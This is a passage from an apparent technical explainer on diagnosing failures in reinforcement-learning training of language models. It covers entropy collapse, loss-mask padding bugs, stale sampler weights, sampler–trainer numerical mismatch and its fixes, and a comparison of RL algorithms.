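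Verma blames PPO-style clipping with equal limits in both directions. In one round, a token with a probability of 1% stops contributing at 1.2%, while a token at 80% can rise to 96%. Common choices can therefore take over before rare good ones become more likely. The next run added a small KL penalty and Clip-Cov, which holds back updates on tokens with both high probability and high advantage. Entropy held at about 0.28, but Verma made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show which one helped. The model still didn't learn. The reward became stable only two runs later, after changes to the reward and to how the loss averages over tokens.

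Verma suggests an alarm when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. That would have come too late in a collapse this fast. If the entropy fell evenly, it would have crossed 0.10 at about step 25, and the alarm would have sounded at about step 35. A steep fall in entropy is a better warning. Low entropy alone is no reason to stop a run, because a model also becomes more certain as it improves. Verma stops a run only if entropy is low, the rewards within groups have stopped varying, and the held-out score has stopped improving.

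To confirm a collapse, the engineer can sample eight answers to each of a few prompts from checkpoints before and after the fall. If the later answers are nearly identical to one another, the engineer can briefly rerun training from the earlier checkpoint, with a lower learning rate or an upper clipping limit of 0.28 instead of 0.2, to see whether that prevents the collapse.

### Padding in the loss and weights that never arrive

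Some faults produce no error message. In each batch, a mask normally keeps the padding after shorter answers out of the loss. Verma describes a bug in veRL, a widely used training library, that made the mask count padding as real text whenever an answer lacked an end-of-sequence token. If such an answer has 200 real tokens and the code pads it to 1,000, four-fifths of its terms in the loss come from padding. The bug also distorted the KL divergence and the advantages. It does the most harm on tasks where many answers reach the length limit before they finish.

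An error in the loss mask may appear in the logs only as a rising share of unfinished answers, but two tests check for it directly. The number of tokens the mask includes should equal the number the model generated, and replacing the padding with other tokens should leave the loss unchanged. For agents, the mask should also exclude text returned by tools, because otherwise the policy learns to imitate search results.

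The sampler can also fail to receive the new weights. In a TRL bug that Verma lists, the sampler released its memory during each update and then resumed without the new weights. The logged reward stayed flat because the original model was still generating the answers. Meanwhile, the trainer kept updating its own copy of the model on those answers, which that copy hadn't generated. The run saves the trainer's copy, so the saved model can get worse while the reward curve stays flat. In a veRL bug, the transfer itself was faulty, and the sampler produced gibberish after the first transfer.

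The engineer can find either fault by comparing checksums of a few weight matrices in both programs after each transfer. Without checksums, the engineer can run the sampler and the saved checkpoint on the same prompts with greedy decoding. By step 50, their answers should still match each other, and at least some should differ from the base model's.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

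The sampler and the trainer can give the same token different probabilities even when their weights are identical. The sampler is usually a fast inference engine such as vLLM. Its GPU routines add numbers in a different order from the trainer's, so the rounding errors differ.

This makes training off-policy, meaning that the policy learns from answers that a slightly different policy wrote. If $\mu$ is the sampler's distribution, $\pi$ the trainer's and $R$ the reward, then

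$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] \neq \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

The code computes the left side, but the right side is the gradient that would raise the reward. In the usual set-up, PPO's ratio doesn't correct this difference, because the trainer recomputes the old probabilities itself. The ratio therefore starts at 1 whatever probability the sampler used.

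For each sampled token, the engineer can log the gap

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{train}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{sampler}}(y_t)$$

right after a weight transfer. A gap that exists before the first update comes from numerical differences, and one that appears later and grows with every step suggests stale weights. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* reports that the average gap was small but that the largest one in a batch came close to 1.0, which means one program gave the token 2.7 times the probability that the other did. In one sentence, the sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", where the trainer's top choice was a colon and a line break.

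Small gaps between the sampler's and the trainer's token probabilities add up over long answers. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) measured a gap of 0.0008 nats per token for ordinary vLLM, in experiments where a student model learned from a teacher's probabilities. At that rate, the gap reaches 6.4 nats over 8,000 tokens, so a typical answer would be about 600 times as probable under the sampler as under the trainer.

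The gap is larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that a tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks a token goes through, and that this greatly increases the number of extreme gaps. Compressing the sampler's weights to save memory also widens the gap. When Verma used 4-bit weights for sampling, 18.6% of token ratios fell outside the range 0.8 to 1.2, and sampling was about 5% slower.

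### The collapses that researchers reported

The cleanest evidence comes from the zero-mismatch experiments, in which a 30-billion-parameter model collapsed only with the ordinary generator. The experiments also included GRPO runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, where the training reward stayed around 0.93 when the probabilities matched. With the ordinary generator, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. The pattern held across three random seeds and with a Llama model, though all the tasks were in mathematics.

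The estimated KL divergence between successive policies, a usual diagnostic, looked normal for the first 700 steps even though the reward was already falling. Using the sampler's own probabilities in the PPO ratio avoided the total collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. A small test on grade-school mathematics suggests why. In the first ten steps, 17.3% of token probabilities moved opposite to the sign of the advantage, compared with none when the probabilities were matched.

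The size of the gap may be a better warning. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, found that the gap grew before every collapse and stayed bounded in stable runs. They traced it mainly to the coarse rounding of bfloat16. FP16, an older 16-bit format, is eight times as precise but covers a narrower range of numbers.

### Fixes for the mismatch

The standard correction multiplies each token's update by $k = \pi_{\text{train}}/\pi_{\text{sampler}}$. This removes the bias in the next-token probabilities, but a few huge ratios can dominate the gradient. For a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues calculate that the upper limit on the gradient's error was more than twenty times as large with the correction as without it. Practical methods therefore cap the ratio, skip tokens with extreme ratios or discard whole answers.

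A single cap treats tokens unevenly. Yu and colleagues show that

$$k = p + (1 - p)\, e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $p$ is the trainer's probability for the token and $\varepsilon$ is the disagreement in log-odds, whose typical size hardly depends on $p$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a token at 10% has a ratio of 2.55 and a token at 99% has a ratio of 1.02. A cap of 2 would cut the first and ignore the second, though the two programs disagree equally about both. Their method uses a cap of $1 + \lambda(1 - p)$, which is tighter for confident tokens, and it had the best average score on all three models they tested.

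Qi and colleagues compared fixes on 1,460 mathematics problems that their starting model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Since the model could already solve every problem sometimes, a sound trainer should reach nearly 100% on them:

| Method | Number format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | bfloat16 | 73% and 84% in two libraries | Collapsed |
| GRPO with capped token ratios | bfloat16 | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
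| GRPO that discards answers with extreme ratios | bfloat16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Plain policy gradient with exact ratios | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

The number format barely affected the starting model's scores, so the benefit came from better training. Training in bfloat16 and sampling in 32-bit precision also prevented the collapse, but sampling took nearly three times as long. The risk with FP16 is that values in very large models may exceed its maximum of about 65,000.

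Corrections to the gradient still optimise the probabilities that the trainer computes, but users get answers from an inference engine, whose probabilities differ. Qi and colleagues think this mismatch explains why the best bfloat16 method scored 34% on the 2024 AIME competition while FP16 reached 39%. Other fixes reduce the mismatch itself. One makes the trainer reuse the sampler's choice of sub-networks, and *QaRL* (2026) trains the model with the same low-precision rounding that its sampler uses.

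The corrections can still work well. In the zero-mismatch experiments, capping token ratios and rejecting answers with a large total gap gave results close to those of the matched run. But the experimenters had that run for comparison, and without one, choosing the thresholds is largely guesswork. An engineer who suspects a mismatch can repeat a few hundred steps with FP16 in both programs. If the gap shrinks and the decline disappears, the reward model was not the cause.

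Long tasks make the problem worse. In TMax, training showed no instability when an agent took fewer than five turns, but instability grew once the agent took more than ten. Lambert reports that recent recipes for such agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped the penalty for moving away from the reference model and instead exclude tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the sampler and the trainer.

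### How much the choice of algorithm matters

Spangher and colleagues tested algorithms against each other with the same 2-billion-parameter base models and the same reward models. The paper gives the number of algorithms as sixteen in one place and seventeen in another, and its results table has eighteen. The study took more than 3,500 training runs. A larger model then compared each algorithm's answers with the base model's on 200 prompts:

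| Algorithm | Win rate on summaries | Win rate on helpful and harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO, with new comparisons during training | 69% | 69% |
| Training on best-of-n answers | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| Policy iteration | 48% | 49% |
| Path consistency learning | 45% | 45% |
| Deep Q-networks | 35% | 42% |

REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method and lacks PPO's clipping. The bottom three algorithms stayed below 50% on both tasks, and also when a smaller model did the judging. With 200 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so only deep Q-networks were clearly worse than the base model, and the top four are hard to separate on summaries. The judge was right only about 70% of the time, which adds uncertainty.

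These are also the best runs from a search over learning rates and other settings, so a typical run would probably do worse. The paper's examples of bad output include a summary that repeats the fragment "increa" until it runs out of space.

Algorithm choice can therefore decide whether a model ends up better or worse than its base, but mostly when one of the options is a method rarely used for language models. Some of the difference between common policy-gradient methods may come from how well each tolerates numerical mismatch. When Qi and colleagues switched to FP16, the algorithms they compared performed almost identically. An engineer whose PPO run has failed can reasonably try REINFORCE with a baseline, which has fewer components that can fail, but switching between GRPO variants is unlikely to fix a model that has fallen below its base.

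### Verma's six other causes

Verma goes further and argues that almost nothing people blame on the algorithm is the algorithm's fault. The book names six other causes and proposes checking them in this order before changing any setting of the optimiser:

| Cause | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Data | Does the base model solve almost none or almost all of the training tasks? |
| Reward | Does the training reward rise while the task score falls? |
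| Evaluation and reporting | Does the held-out score follow the training score, and is the change larger than the variation between seeds? |
| Connections between programs | Is the reward flat, with no error message? |
| Infrastructure | Did a healthy run die suddenly, for example from a full disk or lack of memory? |
| Configuration | Did the run crash at once, for example because of a clipping limit meant for another algorithm? |

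The mismatch evidence supports part of this claim. Rounding differences between two programs are not a flaw in GRPO's mathematics, and changing a number format fixed runs that several algorithmic corrections had not. But an engineer using Verma's questions could easily miss the problem. The 30-billion-parameter run improved for 280 steps and then declined, so its reward neither stayed flat nor crashed early. An engineer following the table might conclude that the infrastructure had failed and check disk space.

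Verma's own example of entropy collapse also fits the claim poorly. The book attributes the collapse to the clipping rule, which is part of the algorithm, and the remedy included a different clipping rule. The claim depends heavily on what counts as the algorithm. If clipping limits, KL estimators and number formats all count as configuration, little remains in the algorithm that could be at fault.

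The claim also rests only on one author's runs on one or a few GPUs, with rewards computed by a program, and the book doesn't count how many failures had each cause. Large clusters have more places where programs can produce different results. The list still gives a sensible order of checks for someone who has checked nothing. An engineer who has confirmed the drop, run the optimization verification test and tried best-of-n sampling has answered most of the questions about data, reward and evaluation. The next step is to measure the gap between sampler and trainer, a check that needs only one batch and isn't among Verma's six questions.
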